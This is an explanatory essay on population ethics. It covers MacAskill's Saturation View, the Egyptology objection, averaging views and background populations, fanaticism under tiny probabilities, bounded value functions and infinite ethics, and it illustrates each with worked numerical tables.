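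This is a major reason why MacAskill prefers to apply the theory to experiences. People with unusual lives still have many ordinary experiences, and people with ordinary lives have some rare ones, so the theory gives less reason to favour one group. It also helps to answer a reader who asked whether having an identical twin with a very similar life gives him less moral worth than other people. One twin would make almost no difference to how full any region of the map is.

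But choosing experiences doesn't remove the preference for novelty. Another reader argues that giving one person a single M&M could be better than giving perfect bliss to infinitely many people, if nobody had ever tasted anything similar and that kind of bliss were already abundant. The same is true of any finite number of people once the region of bliss is close enough to full. MacAskill can reply that this would take an astronomical number of blissful experiences, but he can't rule it out, because a bounded function has to give large gains a tiny value somewhere.

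A reader suggested using a logarithm instead, because it also gives diminishing returns but has no upper limit. Then enough further bliss would always be worth more than the M&M, but the Repugnant Conclusion would return with much larger numbers.

### Is varied torture worse?

If variety matters in the same way for good and bad experiences, a variety of torments is worse than the same torment repeated. In the nine-cell model, ten experiences at −6 of one middle-edge type have a value of about −5.45, while five of that type and five of the opposite one have a value of about −7.73. Some readers found this result implausible.

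MacAskill has only a weak intuition about whether variety makes suffering worse. He observes that traditional hells, such as Dante's, usually contain many different torments, which might suggest that people find variety worse. But the torments often vary so that each punishment fits a sin, and in the story of Sisyphus, who must push a boulder up a hill forever, the repetition is part of the horror.

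He points out that the theory can avoid this result by treating all bad experiences as a single type that affects the whole map equally. Both groups of ten would then have a value of about −7.83. But suffering would still saturate, so a further torment would add less to a world that already contained many. The change also treats good and bad experiences differently, seemingly only because our intuitions about them differ. As noted earlier, discounting repeated pleasures but not repeated pains lacks a justification in the same way.

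### Can welfare itself depend on variety?

The original comparison assumes that everyone in Homogeneity could be as well off as the best-off person in Variety. One reader doubts this because, if everyone is an exact copy of one person, the friends and relatives they remember don't exist and their relationships are an illusion. On theories that count real relationships or satisfied preferences as part of welfare, they would be much worse off than they believe. If they knew the truth, they would probably be less happy, because they would never meet anyone different from themselves.

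This would explain the preference for Variety without any change to the value function, since a varied world would contain more welfare. But it works only if welfare depends on more than a person's own experiences. Hedonists cannot use this explanation, because they have to accept that the copies are as well off as they feel.

Valuing relationships would still allow a larger monoculture. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up points out that we could copy a whole community, or even an improved Earth, with all its relationships intact. The commenter doesn't think this would obviously be worse than a world of many different communities, but the Saturation View implies that it would be worse once there were enough copies. Someone untroubled by a universe of identical Earths may therefore care about relationships rather than variety, in which case they don't need a new value function.

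### Who draws the map?

On the grid, ten experiences at 6 of a middle-edge type are worth 5.45, but ten at 6 of a corner type are worth only 3.75, because a corner type reaches four cells instead of six. The difference depends entirely on where we put the experiences on the grid, not on anything about the experiences themselves. The full theory has no corners, but someone still has to decide how far apart two types are, how far each experience reaches and how much each region can contribute.

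The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* mainly objects that MacAskill and his collaborators fit the map to their own intuitions, so the function will deliver the results they want. The essay argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth valuing by living in different ways, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". On this view, no theorist could draw the map in advance, because it would have to include forms of life that nobody has yet tried.

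The essay's last point may be too strong. We can judge that two experiences are very different without knowing every possible experience, and the essay accepts that its argument would count equally against comparing futures by total welfare. The worry about fitting is harder to answer. The total view has almost nothing to adjust once we know how good each life is, so it is informative when it agrees or disagrees with our judgements. The Saturation View has a distance, a reach, a falloff, a cap and a saturation function, and MacAskill leaves open whether any of them rests on an independent notion such as similarity. If we can adjust all of these until the verdicts seem right, then their seeming right is little evidence for the theory.

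How finely the map divides experiences can by itself change what the theory recommends. One reader describes a life that includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art, all at a very high level. If the map divides experiences into broad kinds, copies of this one life already cover most of it, and the theory gives little reason to object to a world that contains nothing else. If the divisions are very fine, a painter who lives like a monk and paints only one subject adds something new, but so does every other small variation, and the reader worries that we would just be collecting permutations. MacAskill wants the map to record only the variety worth having. He suggests that human-like lives, however diverse, might cover only a small part of it, in which case a future without alien or artificial forms of life would miss most of the value it could have had. If human-like lives covered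 a large part, the same future would be close to the best possible.

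## Should unaffected people change which option is better?

Views that give weight to variety violate separability, as do the average view and most other alternatives to the total view. On all these views, which option is better may depend on people whom the choice cannot affect.

### The Egyptology objection

Suppose ten people are alive today, all at welfare 5, and a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 6. The child would not affect anyone else. The only other people who have ever lived are ten ancient Egyptians.

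| Welfare of each Egyptian | Average without the child | Average with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.05 |
| 15 | 10 | 9.81 |

On the average view, having the child makes the world better if the Egyptians were at 5 and worse if they were at 15, so the couple would have to study ancient Egypt to find out whether having a child would be good. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit gave the now-standard Egyptian example in 1984.

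Separable views avoid the problem entirely but, given the other assumptions described earlier, they must take the critical-level form. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, grant that someone troubled by the Egyptians need not adopt a separable view. An egalitarian might think it bad to create a person who would be much worse off than others in their community. This judgement also depends on people whom the choice doesn't affect, but the child would live among them, so their welfare seems more relevant than the Egyptians'.

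### Adding up the averages of separate periods

The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed in 2023 that we average the lifetime welfare of people born in the same period, such as a year, and then add up the averages. The Egyptians then make no difference to the couple's decision, because they were born in other periods. Like the total view, Grill's view treats losing a long and prosperous future as very bad, since every future period would have added its own average. Economists who study climate policy often use similar formulas, partly for convenience.

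Tarsney and colleagues argue that the objection returns in a slightly different form. On Grill's view, when a woman in ancient Mesoamerica decides whether to have a child, the welfare of Egyptians alive at the time matters to her decision, even though nobody can cross the ocean between them. If fish and insects count too, a couple today might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when huge numbers of cicadas hatch, because a happy child raises the average more in a small group. Distant aliens cause a further problem, because under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, and therefore about who was born in the same period.

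The most serious problem is that the view can favour a change that makes everyone worse off. In the following example, the same three people exist in both outcomes, but in B one of them is born later and all three lose one unit of welfare.

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 21 and 31 (average 26) | 11 (average 11) | 37 |
| Outcome B | 30 (average 30) | 10 and 20 (average 15) | 45 |

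The person who moves is below average in period 1 but above average in period 2, so the move raises both averages. Statisticians call this the Okie paradox, after Will Rogers' joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. One could object that nobody could have been born in a different period, so the person at 20 and the person at 21 are different people. The view would then favour creating the worse-off of two possible people, even though this also makes everyone else worse off.

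The gain comes entirely from regrouping. If we keep everyone's welfare as it is in outcome A but group the person at 21 with the person at 11, the sum of averages rises from 37 to 47. Taking one unit of welfare from everyone then lowers the sum by only 2.

The boundaries between periods can also determine whether adding a life is good. Suppose one person is born in 2030 with a welfare of 5 and another in 2031 with a welfare of 15, and we could add a child with a welfare of 6 in 2030. If each period is a year, the child raises the 2030 average from 5 to 5.5. If each period is two years, the child lowers the average from 10 to about 8.7. Grill suggests a moving average over 30 years, which makes the boundaries less abrupt, but someone still has to choose the number of years.

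Morally important relations, such as belonging to the same community, don't divide people into separate groups that we could draw boundaries around. For example, you may belong to the same community as your grandparents, and they to the same community as theirs, and so on back to an ancient Egyptian whose community you don't share.

The average view puts everyone in one group and the total view puts each person in a group of their own, so neither counts moving people around as an improvement. Both rank outcome A above outcome B, by 21 to 20 on the average view and 63 to 60 on the total view. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that there is no viable view between these two extremes, at least among those that add up group averages.

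### What happens when most people are unaffected?

Even if the Egyptology objection is right, the average view may behave much like a separable view in practice. Tarsney and Thomas prove this for cases with a large enough *background population*, meaning the people whose existence and welfare don't depend on our choice.

Suppose the background population contains N people with an average welfare of 5, and we add n people with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ. Total welfare is then 5N + w₁ + … + wₙ. Dividing this by N + n and subtracting the original average of 5 gives

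change in the average = [(w₁ − 5) + … + (wₙ − 5)] / (N + n).

The denominator is always positive, so the addition is good exactly when the new people's welfare above 5 outweighs their shortfalls below it. The result is the same on a view with a critical level of 5, whatever the size of the background population.

The number of unaffected people, N, matters when we compare additions of different sizes. Suppose we can add either one person at 25, who is 20 above the critical level, or ten people at 8, who are 30 above it in total. Adding the ten is better on the critical-level view. On the average view, we divide the 20 by N + 1 and the 30 by N + 10, and the difference between these divisors matters less as N grows.

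| Background population, averaging 5 | Average after adding one person at 25 | Average after adding ten people at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.82 | 6.50 |
| 17 | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| 100 | 5.20 | 5.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.020 | 5.030 |

Once the background population exceeds 17, adding the ten is also better on the average view. As that population grows, the two views also converge on how much better one change is than another. On the critical-level view, adding the ten is 1.5 times as good as adding the one. On the average view, it is about 1.38 times as good with a background population of 100, and 1.49 times with 1,000.

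This result doesn't answer the Egyptology objection, because the critical level depends on the background population. If that population's average welfare were 10 instead of 5, adding the ten people at 8 would make things worse, however large the background population was. But for a given background population, we can compare additions almost as though the view were separable.

### Which other views become additive?

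Hurka's and Ng's variable-value views also behave like critical-level views when the background population is large enough, with the critical level equal to that population's average welfare. We can't say in general how large the population must be, because some of these views stay close to the total view until it is enormous.

Some egalitarian views come to resemble prioritarianism instead. Suppose we take total welfare and subtract a penalty for inequality, equal to a quarter of the average gap between two people multiplied by the number of people. Suppose also that half of a huge background population are at 0 and half are at 10. Tarsney and Thomas's formula implies that an extra unit of welfare then counts for 1.5 for someone below 0, 1 for someone between 0 and 10, and 0.5 for someone above 10. This is because raising someone from below 0 brings them closer to the whole background population,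 while raising someone above 10 takes them further from it. If the background population is large enough, adding a few more people barely changes these weights, so each person's contribution depends almost entirely on their own welfare.

As the background population grows, rank discounting approaches the total view if its weights level off above zero, at least for people who are no worse off than the worst-off in the background population. In Asheim and Zuber's version, the weights fall towards zero, and the view approaches a form of leximin, which is separable but gives absolute priority to the worse-off. For example, if each weight is 0.9 times the one before and 86 people are already at 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

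### How large is the real background population?

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and fewer than 10¹⁰ are alive today. But Tarsney and Thomas point out that animals may count too. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at all times since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth died each year. This gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar estimate for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

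If a mouse should count for less than a human, we can weight mammals by their lifespan and the number of neurons in their cortex. This reduces the estimate to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the present human population. Alien civilisations could make the background population far larger, but we don't know whether there are any.

To see whether these numbers matter in practice, Tarsney and Thomas consider how much the present generation should sacrifice to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population from existing. They suppose that 10¹⁰ people are alive now, with an average welfare of 1, and that 10¹⁷ people with an average welfare of 2 will live in the future if we avoid the catastrophe. The background population has an average welfare of 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. We can use their results to calculate how much of its welfare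 the present generation should give up to lower the risk by one in a billion.

| View | Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Total | Any size | 2% |

The average view agrees with the total view only when the background population is much larger than the future one. Counting even the lowest estimate of past mammals makes the average view give the catastrophe much more weight, but still 5,000 times less than the total view does. If humanity settled space and created digital minds, the future might contain 10⁵² lives, far more than all the animals in Earth's past. The two views would then agree only if there were a vast number of aliens. The result is therefore more secure for choices that affect small populations than for choices about humanity's whole future.

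We also know very little about the average welfare of the background population. If it consists mostly of small animals that die young, its average may be close to zero, so the average view would behave like the total view. Tarsney and Thomas think the average may well be slightly negative, in which case, on the average view, adding some slightly bad lives would be an improvement.

The dependence on the background population would even let others manipulate us. Suppose everyone in our galaxy accepts the average view and everyone in Andromeda accepts the total view. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of tiny animals with welfare close to zero, then send us proof. We would then have to act almost as if we accepted the total view. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a strong objection, since almost anyone can be exploited in some way.

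### Can we leave out people we can't affect?

We could leave out the Egyptians, and most of the background population, by averaging only over people whose lives lie in our causal future. But Tarsney and Thomas object that we would then be improving only our own part of the world, even if this made the world as a whole worse. They also show that two people who accept this rule can work against each other.

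Suppose Ann acts first and must create one person, either at 0 or at −1. The person at 0 will die before Ben acts, while the person at −1 will live afterwards. Ben must then create either three people at 5 or one at 6.

| Ann creates | Ben creates | Average for Ann | Average for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

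If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and creates one at 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates three at 5, which gives her 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person with the bad life. Both would have preferred the person at 0 and three people at 5, but they don't get this outcome even though they share a theory and know all the facts.

Leaving out the past may not remove the background population either. Most of our choices will barely change how many wild animals live at each welfare level over the next century. Those animals alone give us a background population of at least 10¹² mammals.

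### Should it matter that a life has been lived before?

MacAskill accepts that the past can be relevant to which option is better. In Forethought's draft, he imagines that trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society have already existed, and that we could create either another replica or a new form of life. He thinks it would be natural to prefer the new form for that reason. Anyone who values variety must accept some dependence on what else exists, since an experience can only add variety in relation to others.

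MacAskill claims that the Saturation View limits this dependence to similar experiences. If two populations light no points in common, their values add up, so the welfare of very different aliens doesn't affect what we should create. In the nine-cell model, populations always have a point in common because experiences of every type light the central cell, but he expects that small populations in the full theory typically have none. The view also doesn't need to divide people into groups, since each experience has its own neighbourhood and neighbourhoods can overlap.

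This answers the objection about aliens if their experiences are nothing like ours. It less clearly answers the original objection, because ancient Egyptians enjoyed food, music and the company of their children, as we do. MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences rather than whole lives, and a child born today will probably have many experiences similar to the Egyptians'.

We can test this with a simple map on which each experience lights only its own cell. As before, a cell with total intensity x has brightness x/(x + 1). Suppose the child will have joys of one type worth 10 and pains of another type worth −4, for a lifetime welfare of 6.

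| What the Egyptians experienced | Value the joys add | Value the pains subtract | Net effect of having the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing similar | 0.909 | 0.800 | +0.109 |
| The same joys, worth 10 | 0.043 | 0.800 | −0.757 |
| The same pains, worth −10 | 0.909 | 0.024 | +0.885 |

If the Egyptians had already enjoyed the same pleasures, having the child makes the world worse. McMahan and Parfit objected to this result, which is arguably more troubling here than on the average view. The average view at least counts the child's welfare in full towards the total that we divide. Here, the child's joys count for less than the pains just because someone felt similar joys thousands of years ago. If the Egyptians had suffered the same pains, the child's pains would hardly matter.

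MacAskill can reply that on the version he prefers, which saturates far more slowly, the experiences of every Egyptian who ever lived would make almost no difference. This answers the objection well for the Egyptians, but it relies on the number of similar experiences being small, and we don't know whether that is true of the universe as a whole. If enough distant civilisations have joys like ours but few of our pains, their existence could still make it bad to have the child.

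He recognises a related problem he calls "cheap suffering". If a world already contains enough suffering of some kind, adding any given amount of very similar suffering along with one barely good life can count as an improvement. He replies that this would take astronomical numbers of near-copies, and that our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable. Even so, he considers the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

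## What happens with tiny probabilities and infinite populations?

Additional suffering can count for little on the Saturation View because the view limits how bad a world can be. A value function without limits has a different problem, since a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh anything we could have for certain.

### How adding leads to fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000. The donor can give it to a charity that is certain to prevent one death from malaria with the money, or to one doing speculative research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future.

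A finite prize can also favour the research. Suppose the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the prize is 10¹⁰¹ lives, each worth as much as the life saved from malaria. Weighting each possible result by its probability gives the research an expected value of 10 lives, compared with 1 for preventing malaria. If the malaria charity could save a billion lives, a prize of 10¹¹⁰ lives would again give the research ten times the expected value. Anyone who adds up welfare without limit and maximises its expected value must therefore accept fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a large enough good to the certainty of any given good.

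Diminishing returns aren't enough to prevent fanaticism, where a tiny chance of an enormous good is better than a modest good for certain. Suppose value is the base-10 logarithm of total welfare, so a certain total of 100 has a value of 2. A gamble gives a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous total and otherwise a total of 1, which has a value of 0. The gamble has the higher expected value if the logarithm of the enormous total is above two million, which means the total has more than two million digits. Wilkinson points out that the average view can also be fanatical, because a long or blissful enough life can raise the average as high as we like.

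### A chain of attractive trades

We can also reach fanaticism without assuming that value adds up or that we should maximise its expected value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a thousandth of its current value.

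| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade seems to be an improvement. If each one is, then by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first, even though the person who holds it will almost certainly die that night. We must accept this, reject at least one of the trades, or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call the first response reckless and the second timid. We can't give up transitivity if we rank gambles by a value function that gives each one a number.

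### How a bound stops the chain

Suppose no outcome can be worth more than Vmax, and that failing to win a gamble is worth 0. A chance p of any prize is then worth at most p × Vmax. If we could have an outcome B for certain, no prize can justify the gamble when

p < V(B) / Vmax.

For example, let the value of y happy years be y/(y + 100), which never reaches 1.

| Trades accepted | Value if the ticket works | Expected value |
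|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.0909 | 0.0908 |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 0.9091 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 0.9901 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 0.9999 | 0.9939 |

The sixth trade slightly lowers expected value, so someone who maximises expected value stops after five, with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years.

This function implies very cautious choices. A hundred years for certain is worth half the maximum, so an even chance of a prize, however large, could never justify giving it up. A higher bound would allow more gambles. If the best possible outcome were a trillion times as good as B, the formula would rule out only gambles with a chance of success below one in a trillion.

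According to Forethought's draft, the Saturation View gives a principled point at which to stop taking risks for more welfare. Once a world contains nearly every kind of good experience in abundance, we can multiply its welfare by ten only by adding near-duplicates, which aren't worth even a small risk. This explanation will appeal to people who already value variety, but it also requires the whole map of experiences to have a finite total value. MacAskill thinks there is some independent reason to assume this, because the map is limited, but he adds that one could instead defend the assumption because it leads to an attractive theory.

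One could instead leave value unbounded and ignore very unlikely outcomes, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas object that an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. We could divide a 50% chance of ten happy years into countless slightly different ways those years could go, each too unlikely to count. They construct a better version that ignores only the extreme ends of a gamble's range of outcomes, except to break ties. But it implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

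### The price of a bound

Near an upper bound, even huge improvements barely count. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | An hour of misery |
| Gamble B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | An hour and one second of misery |

If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the bound, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, so A is better. Neither outcome is unlikely, so we can't blame this result on our poor grasp of tiny probabilities.

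Another of their arguments starts with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change the plan so that, in 99 out of 100 cases where it would have succeeded, it saves 10,000 lives, and in the remaining case it saves 999. This seems much better. We then repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, we have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. If saving 1,000 lives was already worth more than 99 per cent of the maximum, this final plan is worse than the original, so at least one of the changes must have made things worse. With a higher bound, the same problem arises for larger numbers.

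The value of what we do can also depend on what exists in distant places. Suppose the value of a world is L/(L + 1), where L is the number of good lives in billions. There is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 999 billion good lives and a 50% chance that no good lives exist anywhere. We can fund one of two projects.

- *Project 1* creates a million billion good lives here if the distant galaxy is inhabited.
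- *Project 2* has an overall chance of 0.1 per cent of creating 999 billion good lives here, and works only if the distant galaxy is empty.

Project 1 is 500 times as likely to work as Project 2 and creates about 1,000 times as many lives. But if the galaxy is inhabited, the world's value is already 0.999, so Project 1 adds at most 0.001, for an expected gain of about 0.0005. Project 2 has an expected gain of about 0.001, so it ranks higher.

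Bounding the value function doesn't stop it from favoring bets on tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. Suppose the value of the world is T/(T + 1), where T is total welfare. If the official history is true, T is 999,999 and another unit of welfare adds about a trillionth. If the conspiracy theory is true, T is 9 and another unit adds about 0.009. Even if the theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, giving one person a unit of welfare if it is true is better than giving 9,000 people a unit each if the official history is true.

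MacAskill can reply that these functions approach their bounds much too quickly. On the version he prefers, value stays close to a simple sum until the number of similar experiences is astronomical, so ordinary choices would rarely have such results. But this also makes the view almost as fanatical as the total view about any prize well short of the bound.

### Is fanaticism the better option?

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. He also distrusts the intuition against it, since people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This weakens the intuition, but doesn't explain why someone who understands the odds might still refuse the gamble.

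One of his arguments is that multiplying everything at stake by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. Suppose x units of welfare are worth x/(x + 10).

| Certain outcome | Gamble | Value of certain outcome | Expected value of gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 90% chance of 2 units | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 100 units | 90% chance of 200 units | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The second choice is the first with everything multiplied by 100, but the ranking reverses. This is a strong objection to someone who thinks that 200 units are twice as good as 100 and uses a bounded function only for risk. It is weaker against MacAskill, who would say that the extra 100 units really are worth less if they are near-duplicates, so the two choices would differ in more than scale.

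Wilkinson also argues that the Egyptology objection arises again when there is risk. If value is bounded, what happened in ancient Egypt can affect which gamble is better, even though we can't change it. A rule for ranking gambles could avoid this if adding a fixed amount of past welfare to every outcome never changed the ranking. Wilkinson shows that such a rule still either implies fanaticism or is open to what he calls the Indology objection.

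Suppose we are extremely uncertain how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. A certain small benefit barely raises our chance of reaching any given total of past and future welfare. With the right kind of uncertainty, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit raises that chance by more, whichever total we choose, so the gamble must be better. But if we first discovered exactly how good life there had been, the gamble would be no better under the rule, whatever we had found. We would therefore know in advance that more research would change our minds. Maximising the expected value of a bounded function avoids this inconsistency, but only because the ranking can then change with the facts about the past.

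Fanaticism has a strange consequence too. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Whatever you win will be finite, so you would always want to swap your winnings for another go. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical theory must either allow a gamble that is better than each of its possible results or deny that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what. Bounded functions avoid this problem but have absurd consequences of their own.

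### When suffering is cheap

Suppose that one kind of suffering lowers the world's value by x/(x + 1), where x is its intensity, and that its intensity has already reached 1,000,000. More suffering of that kind can lower the world's value by at most another millionth. A new, very mild pleasure worth 0.001 adds almost 0.001 if the world contains nothing like it. Adding both the pleasure and any amount of that suffering therefore makes the world better.

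MacAskill points out that anyone who maximises the expected value of a function bounded below will face similar cases, whether or not they care about variety. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain enormous suffering already. You can do nothing, or choose an act that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the value of the universe with suffering is already close enough to the lower bound, the act has a higher expected value than doing nothing.

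We could keep the upper bound on good but let suffering add up without limit. The draft compares this option with two bounded treatments. Suppose good can never be worth more than, say, 1,000.

| Treatment of suffering | Lower limit | Can further suffering become cheap? | Can suffering outweigh the best possible good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | No | Yes |
| Symmetric | −1,000 | Yes | No, it can at most come close to balancing it |
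| Asymmetric | −10,000 | Yes | Yes |

On the linear treatment, added suffering never counts for less, but fanaticism returns, so tiny probabilities of enormous suffering can again decide which option is better. For example, a world certain to be worth −1,000,000 is better than a gamble that almost always produces a near-perfect world but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a world worth −10¹⁹, because the gamble's expected value is about −10,000,000. The linear treatment also ranks the −1,000,000 world above a near-perfect world with an added 1.1 billion slightly bad lives, each worth −0.001.

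The symmetric treatment avoids both results, but it favours wild risks when things are bad. If 10¹⁰ years of misery bring the world within 0.01 per cent of the lower limit, it implies that a 99.9 per cent chance of 10⁸⁰ years of misery is better than 10¹⁰ years for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find lower bounds especially implausible, since another year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it.

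The asymmetric treatment has the same problem near its own limit. It also implies that no amount of good can outweigh a world's suffering once the value of that suffering falls below −1,000. MacAskill isn't sure whether this is a defect or an advantage. He concludes that we have to accept fanaticism, accept that suffering can count for very little, or stop maximising expected value.

### Adding up an infinite world

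Fanaticism also makes infinite worlds relevant to people who doubt that such worlds exist. Suppose that for any finite good, you would prefer a tiny chance of some larger finite good. An infinite good is better still, so you must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas call this *infinity obsession*.

An infinite sum may not measure how good an infinite world is. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare +2 and infinitely many have welfare −1. We can try adding these values one at a time.

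| Order in which we add people | Running total | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|
| +2, −1, +2, −1, … | 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, … | Rises without limit |
| +2, −1, −1, −1, +2, −1, −1, −1, … | 2, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, −2, … | Falls without limit |

Both lists include exactly the same people, and nothing about their welfare tells us which order to use.

If everyone's welfare is positive, the order of addition doesn't affect the total, but different outcomes can have the same total. Infinitely many people at +2 have the same infinite total as infinitely many at +1. Adding a finite amount to this total doesn't change it, whether we save one life or a billion, so the total view can't distinguish ending world hunger from causing a famine. Bostrom discussed this problem, *infinitarian paralysis*, in "Infinite Ethics" (2011).

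### Expanding regions

*Expansionism* compares worlds by adding up the welfare inside a region that grows from some central point. If one world's total eventually stays higher than the other's, that world is better. On this view, a world in which everyone has welfare +2 is better than one in which the same people have +1, and saving a life makes an infinite world better.

If we add up welfare outward from a starting point, the choice of point can affect the result. Suppose people stand in an endless line, one per metre, with everyone to the right of a certain tree at +1 and everyone to the left at −1. If we start at the tree and count equally far in both directions, the two sides cancel out, and the world is as good as an empty one. If we start 100 metres to the right, the total settles at +200, which makes the world better than an empty one. If we start 100 metres to the left, it settles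 at −200, which makes the world worse than an empty one.

MacAskill also objects that expansionism is too sensitive to where things are. Suppose identical happy planets, each worth 1, lie 10 light-years apart along an endless line. We move them to 9.99 light-years apart and add enough miserable planets to subtract a billion units of welfare. Once the region extends about 5 trillion light-years in each direction, the extra happy planets inside it outweigh all the added misery. Expansionism therefore ranks the changed world higher, although nobody on the original planets is better off.

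Even with a fixed centre, expansionism can't rank every pair of worlds. Suppose successive generations have welfare +1, −2, +3, −4 and so on. The running total goes 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, so it never settles above or below zero, and expansionism doesn't determine whether this world is better than an empty one. Where it does rank two worlds, it doesn't determine how much better one is than the other.

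### Hyperreal totals

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes assigning infinite totals more precise values using the *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite ones of many different sizes. If an endless series of people at +1 has a total of ω, the same people at +2 have a total of 2ω. Making one person better off by 1 raises the total from ω to ω + 1, so finite acts again change the total. Ord considers it premature to adopt bounded utility to avoid problems with infinity, because doing so changes how we rank finite options and a technical solution is available.

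His method still has to add up people's welfare in some order. In the earlier example with people at +2 and −1, the first order gives a total of about ω/2 and the second about −ω/4. MacAskill argues that ordering people by their positions in space and time brings back the problem of moving planets closer together.

The generations at +1, −2, +3, −4 and so on also remain a problem. Their running total is positive after every odd-numbered generation and negative after every even-numbered one. Giving it a hyperreal value requires an *ultrafilter*, a mathematical device that determines, among other things, whether the odd or the even positions count. Depending on that choice, the total is about +ω/2 or −ω/2. Ord suggests a "middle path" on which one world is definitely better than another only if it is better under every ultrafilter. This avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves many comparisons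 unsettled. For example, it doesn't determine whether this world is better than one where nobody suffers and most people are at +0.1, which has a total of about ω/10. MacAskill thinks the second world is clearly better.

Hyperreal totals don't prevent fanaticism either. A one-in-a-trillion chance of ω is still worth ω divided by a trillion, which is more than any finite amount.

### Saturation in an infinite world

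The formal statement of the Saturation View covers only worlds with finitely many experiences, but MacAskill extends it to infinite ones. Infinitely many similar experiences fully light their region of the map. Since the whole map has a finite value, every world has a definite value between two limits, regardless of the order or location of its experiences. Adding new kinds of good experience to an infinite monoculture makes it better.

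However, the simplest version doesn't solve the problem of +2 and +1. If both worlds contain infinitely many experiences of the same types, and these experiences reach equally far, the worlds fill the same regions and have equal value. The draft's second version measures intensity with hyperreal numbers. Even a region with infinite intensity is then an infinitely small amount short of full brightness, so more welfare can still improve it.

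The following table compares these methods. The last column is for the case where the joys and sufferings fill parts of the map with equal total value.

| Method | Everyone at +2 instead of +1 | Saving a life when similar ones already fill the map | +1, −2, +3, −4, … compared with an empty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary infinite sum | Equal | No difference | No total |
| Expanding regions | Better | Better | Open |
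| Hyperreal totals | Better | Better | Open |
| Saturation, ordinary infinity | Equal | No difference | Equal |
| Saturation, hyperreal intensity | Better by an infinitely small amount | Better by an infinitely small amount | Equal except for an infinitely small difference, whose direction is open |

The middle column may describe our situation. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up to Forethought's draft argues that an infinite universe that is large and varied enough would already contain every possible type of experience infinitely many times. Every region of the map would then be full, and nothing we did could add value. Another reader, writing on Forethought's newsletter, concludes that even murder would make no difference to how good the world is.

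MacAskill accepts that we may well live in such a universe, and leans towards the hyperreal version partly for this reason. On that version, a murder makes the world worse, but only by an infinitely small amount. The commenter thinks the problem is especially bad for the Saturation View because that view isn't separable. On a separable view, we could still judge a local change good without knowing what the rest of the universe contains.

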